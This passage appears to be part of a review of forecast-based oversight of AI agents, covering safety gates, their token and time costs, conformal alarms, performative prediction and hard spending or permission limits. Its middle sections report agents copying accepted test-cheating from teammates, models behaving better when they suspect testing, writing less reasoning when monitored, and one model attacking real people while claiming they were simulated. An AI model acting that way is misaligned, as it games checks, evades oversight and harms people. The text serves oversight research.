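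Their experiments measured success rather than safety and used older agents than the Zhao study did. But the newer agents also made limited use of advice, which fits the same pattern. An overseer cannot rely on an agent to use forecasts just because they are available.

### Forecasts beyond the next action

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents' response to them. Seven models predicted rule violations in recorded runs, looking up to six actions ahead in HarnessAudit and three in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action, even when overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Overall accuracy mostly reflects the many harmless actions.

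The size of the fall varied between models. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly, and some other models recovered at later steps in the household tasks. Part of the loss is probably unavoidable, because a recorded run contains only one of the paths the agent might have taken. A world model can correctly predict the consequences of a likely next action and still miss the violation if the agent did something else.

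Forecasts of a single step are imperfect too. SeerGuard's model correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next phone screen, compared with 83% for people. Better predictions also do not automatically make a model better at recognising harm. Yu and colleagues also tested MobileWorld, a model trained to predict screens but not to recognise danger. It answered slightly more of the same questions correctly than the general model it was built from (71% compared with 70%), but it was worse at detecting unsafe runs (an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.67).

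### Replacing the forecasts with wrong ones

If a gate makes an agent safer because of what the forecasts contain, wrong forecasts should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the feedback in the gated design. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B in HarnessAudit:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts or gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
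| Irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of a sandbox test | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When the world model's forecasts were inverted, the gate allowed actions the model had rated as risky and blocked those it had rated as safe. The safety score still rose to 90.1. Most actions are harmless, so the inverted gate would have stopped most of the agent's work, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. With inverted forecasts, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but 4.7 for completion. A safety score alone therefore cannot show whether a gate detects dangerous actions or blocks everything.

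The test with irrelevant explanations removed only part of the information in each forecast. The researchers replaced the reason for each verdict with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders, and removed the suggested alternatives. They kept the verdict, so the gate still had the world model's assessment of which actions were risky. Compared with normal forecasts, Qwen's safety rose by 3.5 points and its completion fell by 10.5 points. Without the real reason for a block, an agent is likely to have more trouble finding an acceptable alternative.

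GLM responded in a similar way, but Gemini became less safe and finished less work when it had no meaningful explanations, so at least one agent seems to have used them. Zhao and colleagues conclude more generally that the agents did not use the forecasts faithfully. The study does not include a gate that blocks the same share of actions at random, which would have better tested how much the verdicts contribute.

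In the sandbox test, the system ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment instead of forecasting its result, then checked the actual result against the available safety rules. Compared with normal forecasts, this made almost no difference to safety for Qwen or GLM, but it raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4. Errors in predicting the next step were evidently not the main problem for Qwen and GLM.

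None of the three became fully safe with the sandbox. The sandbox shows what one action does in the current state, but the rules may not cover every kind of harm, and a safe result now does not ensure that the agent will make safe decisions later.

A household run with ordinary forecasts shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent proposed to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. It then proposed pouring again. The world model flagged that the strip was still live but scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring could manage the hazard. The gate let the action through, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

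### What the checks cost

Forecasts use computing time, and a gate may need several for one action. In HarnessAudit, the average task used about 135,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) without forecasts, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate. The gate multiplied token use by about 6.3 there and by 3.2 in the household tasks, because each check resends the history and the rules, and each blocked action makes the agent plan again.

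SafePred's developers measured a smaller increase. Their guard used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent, but the average time per task rose from 79 to 233 seconds.

Guards that cut runs short can save money and time. SafeMCP reduced the number of calls to the agent's model from 584 to 382 and the total cost from $2.42 to $1.50, because the guard's own model is cheap and unsafe paths ended sooner. SeerGuard's check takes about 1.7 seconds per action, yet the average time per phone task fell slightly, from 3.49 minutes to 3.35, partly because the agent no longer finished some tasks.

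For an agent that acts every 4 seconds, a check like SeerGuard's would add about 40% to the time per action. SafePred took 7.7 seconds per check when Lin and colleagues ran it on SafetyDrift, which would nearly triple the time per action. DreamGuard's delay is negligible, at about 25 milliseconds, because it updates a short summary instead of rereading the whole run. All three are much faster than a person who needs 2 minutes.

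### Where the safety gains come from

The world models that Zhao and colleagues tested were mostly general-purpose models, while four of the five systems use guards trained for the job. When Wang and colleagues left out the training stage that teaches SafeMCP how its environment behaves, the safety rate on ToolEmu with GPT-4o-mini fell from 98% to 80%. Many of the tests run by the systems' developers also involve planted instructions, where the danger may already be visible in the agent's next action, and forecasts are most reliable one step ahead.

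*JANUS* gives the most direct estimate of how much a forecast adds. Across three benchmarks, attacks succeeded about 43% of the time without a guard, 7.2% with the full system, and 12.3% when the guard gave its verdict without first writing a forecast. The guard without forecasts therefore achieved about 86% of the full system's reduction in attack success. When a summary of what actually happened next replaced the forecast, attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time, so more accurate forecasts could still help a little.

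The forecast had a larger effect on useful work. Without it, the agent's score on AgentDojo's harmless tasks fell from 0.68 to 0.56. Even this comparison may exaggerate the value of forecasting, because the guard was trained to judge actions using a forecast summary.

DreamGuard shows a similar pattern. Without predicting the next state, it caught almost the same share of unsafe runs on ASSE-Security (76% instead of 77%), but it wrongly flagged 25% of safe runs instead of 10%.

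These results fit with Zhao's. Much of the protection seems to come from checking each action and being able to stop it, which may be why a gate driven by an agent's internal states and one driven by a language model prevented similar numbers of violations. Forecasts seem to help mainly by making the check more selective, so the agent can finish more of its legitimate work. This selectivity matters more for a gate than for advice, just as a controller that corrects forcefully needs a more accurate prediction.

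Anyone considering a world-model guardrail should compare it with a gate that judges the proposed action without a forecast, as well as with an unguarded agent. The comparison between the two gates is fair only if both let the agent complete the same amount of legitimate work. Otherwise, the gate that blocks more of that work may look safer.

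## Agents that change, or that respond to being predicted

Forecasts can make a gate more selective only while the agent keeps behaving as it did when the forecaster's training data was recorded. A robot arm mostly meets this condition. Wear and changing loads create a mismatch between the arm and its model, but the arm does not move differently because someone has modelled it. An AI agent can change from one week to the next, behave differently in use than in the tests that supplied the data, or respond to the predictions themselves.

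### New versions and new surroundings

A developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, more than half of the misbehaviour rates in OpenAI's release forecasts changed substantially. A new version can also misbehave in a way that nobody was measuring. Williams and colleagues describe calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that their simulation later badly underestimated, as new in GPT-5.1. A predictor trained only on logs of the previous version would have had no examples of it.

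Behaviour can also change while the model version stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed with the next release. Some of this variation may come from edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

Other agents can change an agent's behaviour within minutes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Honest agents submitted correct code or reported the fault, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the expected wrong answer.

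Some agents worked alone, while others could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually with each one marked as accepted or rejected. The table shows results for one model, GPT-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A record of honest work | 4% |
| No record, but a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
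| A teammate's cheat, usually marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

A predictor fitted to agents working alone would badly underestimate cheating in a team. Its errors would also cluster. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, an average of about one would cheat per round, and the chance of at least one cheating would be 69%. If the record then showed that the cheat had been accepted, and the other 15 agents all read it, about 14 of them would probably cheat in the next round.

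The effect depends on the model. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6-terra's went up less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The change in behaviour seems to depend on what is in the agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A predictor could therefore detect the cause if it had access to everything the agent has read, but not if it had only the agent's own past actions.

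Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour, compared with 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, so the rates in ordinary work could be much lower.

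### Tests that the agent recognises

Harmful actions are rare in real use, so developers get much of their data on them from tests, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

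Researchers call a model's suspicion that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model voiced this suspicion so often.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested makes test data misleading only if it changes what the agent does and is more common in tests than in real use. The second condition does not always hold. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told they were deployed still put the probability of being evaluated at 15 to 55%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A strange request that makes an agent suspicious in a test should also make it suspicious in real use, so the test is still representative.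 Clumsily simulated files or tools are a bigger problem because real users' computers do not contain them.

Developers can reduce this difference by testing on real material. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with a new model, the model showed close to the same level of evaluation awareness as in actual use, and far less than in traditional tests.

### Whether suspicion changes conduct

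Some models behave better when told they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias.

The blogger peralice (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold up, a predictor fitted to runs with the added line would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating without it by a factor of about five, but would be nearly right for Fable 5.1. A correction worked out on one version could therefore fail on the next.

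Anthropic has looked for the effect inside its models. A judge model concluded that internal signs of suspicion were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

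By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that only telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Their tests at OpenAI used long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. The results depended on what the agent thought the test was for. Naming the right objective and naming a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

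All six models in that study did worse in tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong objective. A predictor trained on those tests would therefore overestimate failures in real use and raise too many alarms. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that a predictor will miss harm because the agent behaved better in tests than it does in real use.

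Experiments that alter a model's internal states are also harder to interpret than they appear. When earlier researchers weakened the internal signals linked to models' suspicion that they were being tested, the models refused fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the suspicion had been making them refuse. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, got the same result with the model QwQ-32B by fixing the activity of 5,000 of its neurons. But the loss of written suspicion explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also directly push the model towards refusing. Unwritten suspicion may account for some of the rest.

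An agent's stated suspicion that it is being tested can also be a poor guide to why it acts as it does. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they used. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation.

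These results are less contradictory than they look, because an agent that already suspects a test in nearly every run learns little from being told that it is being tested. A note that doesn't change its behaviour therefore does not prove that suspicion is harmless. The effect also differs in size and direction between models and tasks, so there is no standard correction. Someone building a predictor has to compare behaviour in tests and in real use for the particular version they oversee, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

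Even that comparison may not reveal why the behaviour differs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose behaviour is disrupted by unfamiliar features of a test from one that uses those features to decide which goals to pursue. More varied tests may fix the first problem, but if the agent is choosing its goals this way, no finite set of tests can establish how it behaves when those features are absent.

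### Predictions that change behaviour

A forecast that a road will be congested can send enough drivers elsewhere to keep it clear. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call cases like this *performative prediction*, in which the choice of predictor affects the data it is supposed to predict.

Oversight can itself change how an agent behaves. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching, which leaves less text to base predictions on. Interventions also affect the rest of a run. In the gate experiment by Fayyazi and colleagues, 70% of the violations blocked by a single check still happened later in the same run.

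The natural response is to retrain the predictor on the latest data, but the new predictor changes the agent's behaviour again. This process may settle on a predictor that stays the same when retrained on the data it helped to produce, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable.

Suppose that when the predictor forecasts t unauthorised shortcuts per 1,000 actions, the agent takes on average

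m + e × t

Here m is the rate when the forecast is zero, and e is the change in the rate for each additional shortcut predicted. If a high forecast leads to closer review and the agent responds by behaving better, e is negative. If the agent can see the forecast and takes it as a sign of what is acceptable, e is positive. Retraining replaces the old prediction with the rate just observed:

next t = m + e × t

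The prediction t stops changing when t = m + e × t, which happens at t = m/(1 − e). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that value by e, so a prediction that starts elsewhere converges to it only if e is between −1 and 1. In a loop with a Smith predictor, M is similarly the factor by which the residual changes on each trip around the loop.

In the table, m is 30 and the first prediction is 10.

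| e | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10, 25, 17.5, 21.3, 19.4 | Settles at 20 |
| −1 | 10, 20, 10, 20, 10 | Alternates forever |
| −1.5 | 10, 15, 7.5, 18.8, 1.9 | Swings grow |
| 0.5 | 10, 35, 47.5, 53.8, 56.9 | Settles at 60 |
| 1.2 | 10, 42, 80.4, 126.5, 181.8 | Keeps rising |

When e is −1.5, a low forecast leads the overseer to relax, and shortcuts increase. The next forecast is therefore high, and the overseer tightens oversight too much. The swings stop growing only because the rate of shortcuts cannot fall below zero.

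The general theorem concerns predictors trained to minimise a loss, a number that measures how bad their errors are. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition for retraining to converge to a single stable point as

sensitivity < γ/β

The sensitivity is the most that the data can shift when the predictor's settings change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ in every direction at every setting of the predictor, and β limits how quickly its slope changes when the settings or the data change. For the squared error in the one-line case, γ and β are equal and the sensitivity is the size of e, so the theorem gives the same limits of −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining may never settle if any of the conditions fails.

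A neural network's loss usually does not curve upwards everywhere as its parameters vary, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on the network's predictions rather than on its parameters.

Slower retraining can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method that prevents large jumps from one predictor to the next. In the one-line case, suppose each retraining moves the prediction only halfway to the newly observed rate. With e at −1.5, the predictions go 10, 12.5, 11.9 and settle at 12, for the same reason that the bather in the shower does better by correcting half the error. Slower retraining does not help when e is above 1, because even a small step then moves the prediction further from the stable value.

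### Accurate predictors and bad oversight

A predictor's forecasts can stabilise and be accurate while making the agent behave worse. When e is 0.5, the final forecast of 60 shortcuts is exactly right on average, but the agent would take only 30 if the forecast were zero. Retraining has corrected the forecast by doubling the number of shortcuts, which a check of the forecast's accuracy would not reveal. To detect the increase, an overseer would have to compare the number of shortcuts with and without the predictor.

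The same mathematics applies to any decision that people keep adjusting to recent data, such as how many hours a day to spend on review. Suppose agents document their work better when they expect more review, so that each hour of review is worth 0.8 times the number of hours reviewed per day. If the daily cost is half the square of the hours, 10 hours of review produce 80 units of value and cost 50, for a net gain of 30.

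An overseer who looks at the latest data sees that an hour of review is worth 8 units and cuts review to 8 hours, which would be the best choice if that value stayed fixed. But after the cut an hour is worth only 6.4 units, so the overseer cuts again to 6.4 hours. The net gain falls from 30 to 19.2 and then to 12.3. Although each cut is correct for the data at the time, the process ends with no review and no gain, which is the worst possible result.

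Miller and colleagues (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this can happen when the sensitivity is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining still converges. They also give an example in which the stable point can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

Outside the conditions of the theorem, there may also be several stable points. If agents tend to do what most agents are forecast to do, forecasts that few will cheat and that nearly all will cheat could both come true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows why the predictor's training matters in this case. Repeated retraining ends up at one outcome or the other depending on where it starts. A predictor rewarded for its accuracy after its forecast has taken effect has a reason to choose the forecast that makes the agents easiest to predict, whether or not they behave well.

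Training can also adapt the agent to the predictor, and training an agent against its monitor can make the monitor less informative.

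## Detecting a wrong prediction and falling back

A predictor doesn't stay accurate for long if the agent it models keeps changing. The overseer therefore needs a way to notice when predictions go wrong, and a safe way to carry on until someone fixes the predictor.

### Comparing outcomes with predictions

The basic check is to compare each outcome, when it arrives, with the prediction made for that moment. The difference is the residual, which the Smith predictor already uses. It may be a distance for a robot arm, but only a yes or no for an AI agent, such as whether the agent ran the tests as forecast. A residual above some threshold raises an alarm. A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one lets small errors build up unnoticed.

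Some planners already stop when an outcome doesn't match their prediction. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot's planner attaches an expected outcome to each step. If the planner predicts that two glued blocks will rise together but they separate, the sequence stops by default, and the planner can revise its plan or its model of the glue. *As Expected?* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that issues actions in batches. A mismatch ends the batch and triggers a new plan. A false mismatch wastes a round of planning, while a missed one leaves the agent following an outdated plan until a later check catches it.

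A reviewer learns of a departure from the forecast only after the reviewer's delay. If that delay is 2 minutes, the agent has taken 30 more actions by then. Software can compare each logged action with its forecast almost immediately and pause the agent, but it cannot check the forecast of a later outcome, such as a customer's complaint a week later, until that outcome is known.

A late residual is useful only if the error it reveals is still going on. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, compare the delay with the errors' memory, L, the number of steps over which the correlation between errors falls to 37%. In their simplest simulated case, the correlation left after a delay of τ steps is

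exp(−τ/L)

With a delay of 30 steps and a memory of 6, less than 1% is left, so the alarm is almost no help in judging the current forecast. With a memory of 100 steps, 74% is left. A late alarm is therefore much more useful for a lasting problem, such as a new model version that the predictor was not trained on, than for a brief error. The ratio τ/L explained performance well when the errors themselves were correlated, but less well when only their sizes were correlated.

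### A band built from past errors

Conformal prediction replaces a guessed threshold with one that has a known error rate. It turns past errors into a band around the next prediction that has a stated chance of containing the outcome. Suppose an overseer has N past errors and accepts a miss rate of α. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the usual rule, which is to sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number

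k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 past errors and a target of 90%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the band extends to the 90th smallest error. If that error is 4 millimetres, the arm will be within 4 millimetres of its predicted position with at least 90% probability.

If the order of the 99 old errors and the next one carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. This guarantee requires no model of the arm, and it holds even for a poor predictor, although the band is then wider.

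Higher targets need more data. A 99% band built from 99 errors extends to the largest of them. A 99.9% band needs at least 999 errors, and with fewer it has to include every possible outcome.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 errors the overseer might have collected. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) restates a formula which implies that the true coverage of a band like this differs from 90% by an average of at most 6 percentage points.

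The stability theorem for learned predictors required an error bound that always holds, but conformal prediction provides one that fails at a known rate. These failures may not be spread evenly across runs. If an agent behaves harmfully in 1 run out of 1,000, a 90% prediction band can achieve 90% coverage while missing every harmful run.

An overseer usually cares about a whole run rather than one step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) defines a run as covered only if every step falls inside its band. If errors are independent and each band has 90% coverage, only about 4% of 30-step runs would be covered. Raising each band's coverage to 99.67% would guarantee 90% coverage for the run, but would require at least 299 past errors for every step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this requirement by recording only the worst error in each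 past run, so 99 runs are enough for a band that holds throughout the next run.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, set an alarm this way for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. They trained a world model only on normal runs and tried two warning scores. One was the residual, and the other was the model's uncertainty about its forecast, which is available before the outcome. They scored each run by its highest smoothed value and set the threshold using normal runs held back from training. They report that both scores beat five other methods of detecting failures.

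The guarantee is that at most a share α of normal runs will trigger a false alarm. It does not limit how many failures the alarm misses, because the threshold was set using only normal runs. If worn parts or a drifting sensor make normal runs look different from those used to set the threshold, the false-alarm rate is no longer guaranteed.

For coding agents, *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor to decide during a run whether to intervene, within a set limit on false alarms. On a set of software bugs, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens with a false-positive rate of 13.6%. The precision of the agent's output rose only from 18.3% to 21.6%, so the main benefit was that failed runs used fewer tokens.

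### When the overseer's actions change the errors

Exchangeability fails once the band affects what happens next. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a car that predicts a pedestrian's path. Engineers record how far pedestrians stray from the prediction when the car drives cautiously, and build a band from those errors. The band is narrower than the original safety margin, so the car can drive faster. Pedestrians react differently to the faster car, so the recorded errors no longer describe their behaviour. An overseer who reviews an agent less because its recent residuals were small creates the same problem.

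One remedy is to limit how far the other party's behaviour can shift. If each unit of change in the car's plan can move the pedestrian by at most 0.5 metres, a plan that changes by 0.4 units needs a band 0.2 metres wider. The car then drives with the new plan, collects new errors and repeats the calculation. The method must start from a plan already known to be safe, and it needs at least 150 runs to calculate a finite 90% band that is valid with 95% confidence. Nobody knows the equivalent of the 0.5-metre limit for an AI agent.

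Another remedy is to recalibrate repeatedly until the band and the behaviour settle. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) gives conditions under which this happens, and the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% in simulations with two or three interacting agents. But convergence does not guarantee coverage after each intermediate update, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

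Adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, makes no assumption about how the data change. It replaces the fixed miss rate with a working rate that moves after every outcome:

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the band and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the band, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The working rate cannot move far below 0, where the band includes everything, or far above 1, where it includes nothing, so the misses must average about 10%.

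With these settings, Gibbs and Candès's formula limits the gap between the actual and target miss rates to 181/T after T predictions, or about 18 percentage points after 1,000 and 1.8 after 10,000. In a test on share prices, a fixed band failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive band's miss rate stayed near the target.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage. A method that included every possible outcome nine times out of ten and none the tenth time would also reach 90%, without giving the overseer any information. The agent could also behave unpredictably for an hour before the band widened enough to include its behaviour.

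Delay weakens the guarantee further. El Halabi and Brandt show that with a delay of 30 steps, the method splits into 30 interleaved sequences, each updated only on every thirtieth outcome. The limit on the gap becomes 30 times looser. An agent that acts every 4 seconds would need two weeks of continuous work, instead of 11 hours, to reach a guarantee of 1.8 percentage points. In practice the band may adapt much sooner, because these limits are calculated for the worst possible data.

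Holding the average too tightly also causes problems. Even a perfect 90% band usually won't miss exactly 1,000 times in 10,000 predictions, because chance typically moves the count by about 30. A method that allows less variation has to widen or narrow good bands just to correct the count. Gui and colleagues prove that enforcing the average adds no penalty, in terms of growth rate, if the permitted gap shrinks no faster than 1/√T. If it shrinks faster, coverage at individual moments must get worse.

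Late outcomes can also distort estimates of how often the predictor fails. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves a guarantee for late outcomes only when the delay does not depend on whether the prediction was right. The results of an agent's harmless actions often appear at once, while a leaked password may go unnoticed for months. The residuals that arrive first would then make the predictor look better than it is.

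### Guessing ahead and discarding wrong guesses

A wrong prediction does little harm if nothing permanent depends on it. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses this to speed up language-model agents. While a slow model or tool works on a step, a fast model guesses the result, and the system starts the next step from that guess. When the real result arrives, the system compares it with the guess. If they match, it keeps the extra work. Otherwise, it discards that work and continues from the real result. The final sequence of actions is the same as it would have been without guessing.

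| Task | What the fast model guessed | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The opponent's move, with three guesses | 54.7% |
| Online shop | The calls needed to answer the customer | 22–38% |
| Web search | The next call, with three guesses | up to 46% |

In chess, this reduced the time taken by 19.5%. Wrong guesses waste only computation, so a predictor that is wrong almost half the time is still useful.

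Predicting several steps ahead is much harder than predicting one. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a chain of predicted commands exactly matched what agents did on terminal tasks. The rate was 20.9% for one step, 2.4% for three and 1.2% for five. If errors were independent, the five-step rate would have been 0.04%, so the successes evidently cluster in predictable stretches. The paper's system avoids long chains by predicting only a slow command that the agent will probably need later. It runs that command in an isolated copy of the computer and uses the result only if the agent issues exactly the same command from the same state. In replays of recorded runs, the full system reduced total time by 12 to 33% on average, depending on the model's speed.

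Both systems must be able to undo a wrong guess. This is trivial in chess, and a computer's files can be restored from a snapshot. Ye and colleagues warn against acting on a guess when the action is something like deleting records or placing orders. A refund can repair a mistaken order, but an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. *AOSpec* excludes any effect it cannot isolate.

Ye and colleagues count a human reply as one of the slow results a system can guess. An agent could therefore assume that its overseer will approve the last batch of work and continue in an isolated copy during the review. The earlier job of 600 actions, with a 2-minute review after every 30, takes 80 minutes if the agent stops for each review, but 42 minutes if it works ahead and the overseer approves every batch. Nothing takes permanent effect without approval, and if the overseer rejects a batch,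 the agent loses at most the 2 minutes of work that followed it.

Ye and colleagues also tested a looser design in which guesses take effect immediately. A fast model adjusted a computer's scheduling setting every second, and a slow model overrode it every 10 to 15 seconds. In one test, the slowest responses took about 38 milliseconds with both models, 54 with the slow model alone and 103 with no tuning. The fast model alone ended up with a worse setting than the two models together. This design is safe only because a bad setting does no lasting damage before the next correction.

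### Limits that hold whatever the prediction

Teleoperation engineers can limit a system's energy to keep it stable without trusting any predictor. A system is passive if it cannot give out more energy than it has received or stored. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, explains that connecting two passive systems produces another passive system, and that a feedback loop between them is stable. An engineer can therefore guarantee stability without a model of the objects the robot will touch, provided those objects are passive too.

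Delay breaks passivity. Suppose an operator presses a remote arm into a springy surface and feels the force late. The hand meets less resistance than it should while pressing in, and as it draws back, the handle still pushes with the larger force from a moment ago. The hand gets back more energy than it put in, and the extra energy can feed an oscillation.

Wave variables remove the extra energy by changing what the two sides send each other. Instead of velocity and force, each side sends a mixture of the two:

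u = (b × velocity + force) / √(2b)

w = (b × velocity − force) / √(2b)

The wave u travels to the robot and the wave w returns. The engineer chooses the constant b. The power entering the link, velocity × force, always equals u²/2 − w²/2. With b = 2, a velocity of 3 and a force of 2, u is 4 and w is 2, so the power is 8 − 2 = 6, which matches 3 × 2. The delay stores a wave's energy and releases it later without creating any, so the link remains passive at any constant delay.

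This protection makes the system less responsive. Waves can bounce between the two ends, so the arm takes a long time to settle. Increasing b gives the operator a stronger sense of contact but makes the arm feel heavier. Niemeyer and colleagues add that requiring every part to be passive can be overly cautious, because some systems with an active part are stable as a whole. In *Passive Stability and Adaptive Control of Teleoperated System using Wave Variables*, a small remote-controlled car also oscillated and converged slowly at long delays until the researchers added predictors.

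*Wave-Based Teleoperation with Prediction* (Munir and Book, 2001) shows how to add a predictor without giving up the guarantee. The predictor estimates the robot's state from delayed measurements, projects it forward by the round-trip delay and computes a correction to the returning wave. An energy regulator tracks how much energy it has removed from the returning wave and limits the correction so that the corrected wave never carries more energy in total than the original.

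In a simulation with a 1-second round-trip delay, the arm took almost 20 seconds to come to rest without prediction and 3 seconds with it. A bad model could make the movement worse but could not add energy to the link, because the regulator checks measured energy and does not rely on the forecast being right. The method assumes a constant delay.

An overseer can put similar limits on an AI agent. Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend $500 between reviews. A predictor can decide which purchases go through without a person, but the payment system checks the running total, so the agent cannot spend more than $500 before the next review even if the predictor is wrong. Permissions also make some actions impossible, and holding every irreversible action for approval protects against errors that nobody could correct later. Software that the agent cannot change has to enforce these limits,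 because the agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

A limit on energy guards against every way the delayed link could make the arm unstable, but no limit on a single quantity guards against every way an agent can do harm. A spending limit, for example, wouldn't stop an agent from revealing a trade secret in an email. Limits on agents also don't combine as passive systems do, because agents that are harmless alone can do harm together. If one agent can read customer records but not send email, and another can send email but not read the records, together they can leak them. Similarly, 1,000 agents with a limit of $500 each could spend $500,000.

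The surroundings also differ, because a passive object cannot return more energy than it received, whereas a website or another agent can give an agent new instructions. Passivity guarantees only stability, so a stable surgical arm can still cut in the wrong place, just as an agent can stay within its budget and buy the wrong thing.

### How often to pause

When an alarm sounds, the overseer should stop relying on the predictor. A robot's operator can return to move-and-wait, and an agent's overseer can pause it or require approval for each action. Regular checkpoints limit the damage from wrong predictions that don't trigger an alarm. Their spacing depends on how much forecast error the overseer can tolerate.

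For a machine whose forecast error doubles every d seconds, an error of ε grows to the tolerable limit E after

d × log₂(E/ε) seconds

If the error starts at 1 millimetre, doubles every 2 seconds and must stay below 8 millimetres, the forecast is usable for three doublings, or 6 seconds. A 3-second measurement delay uses up half of that time, leaving 3 seconds between checkpoints. Halving the starting error would add only 2 seconds.

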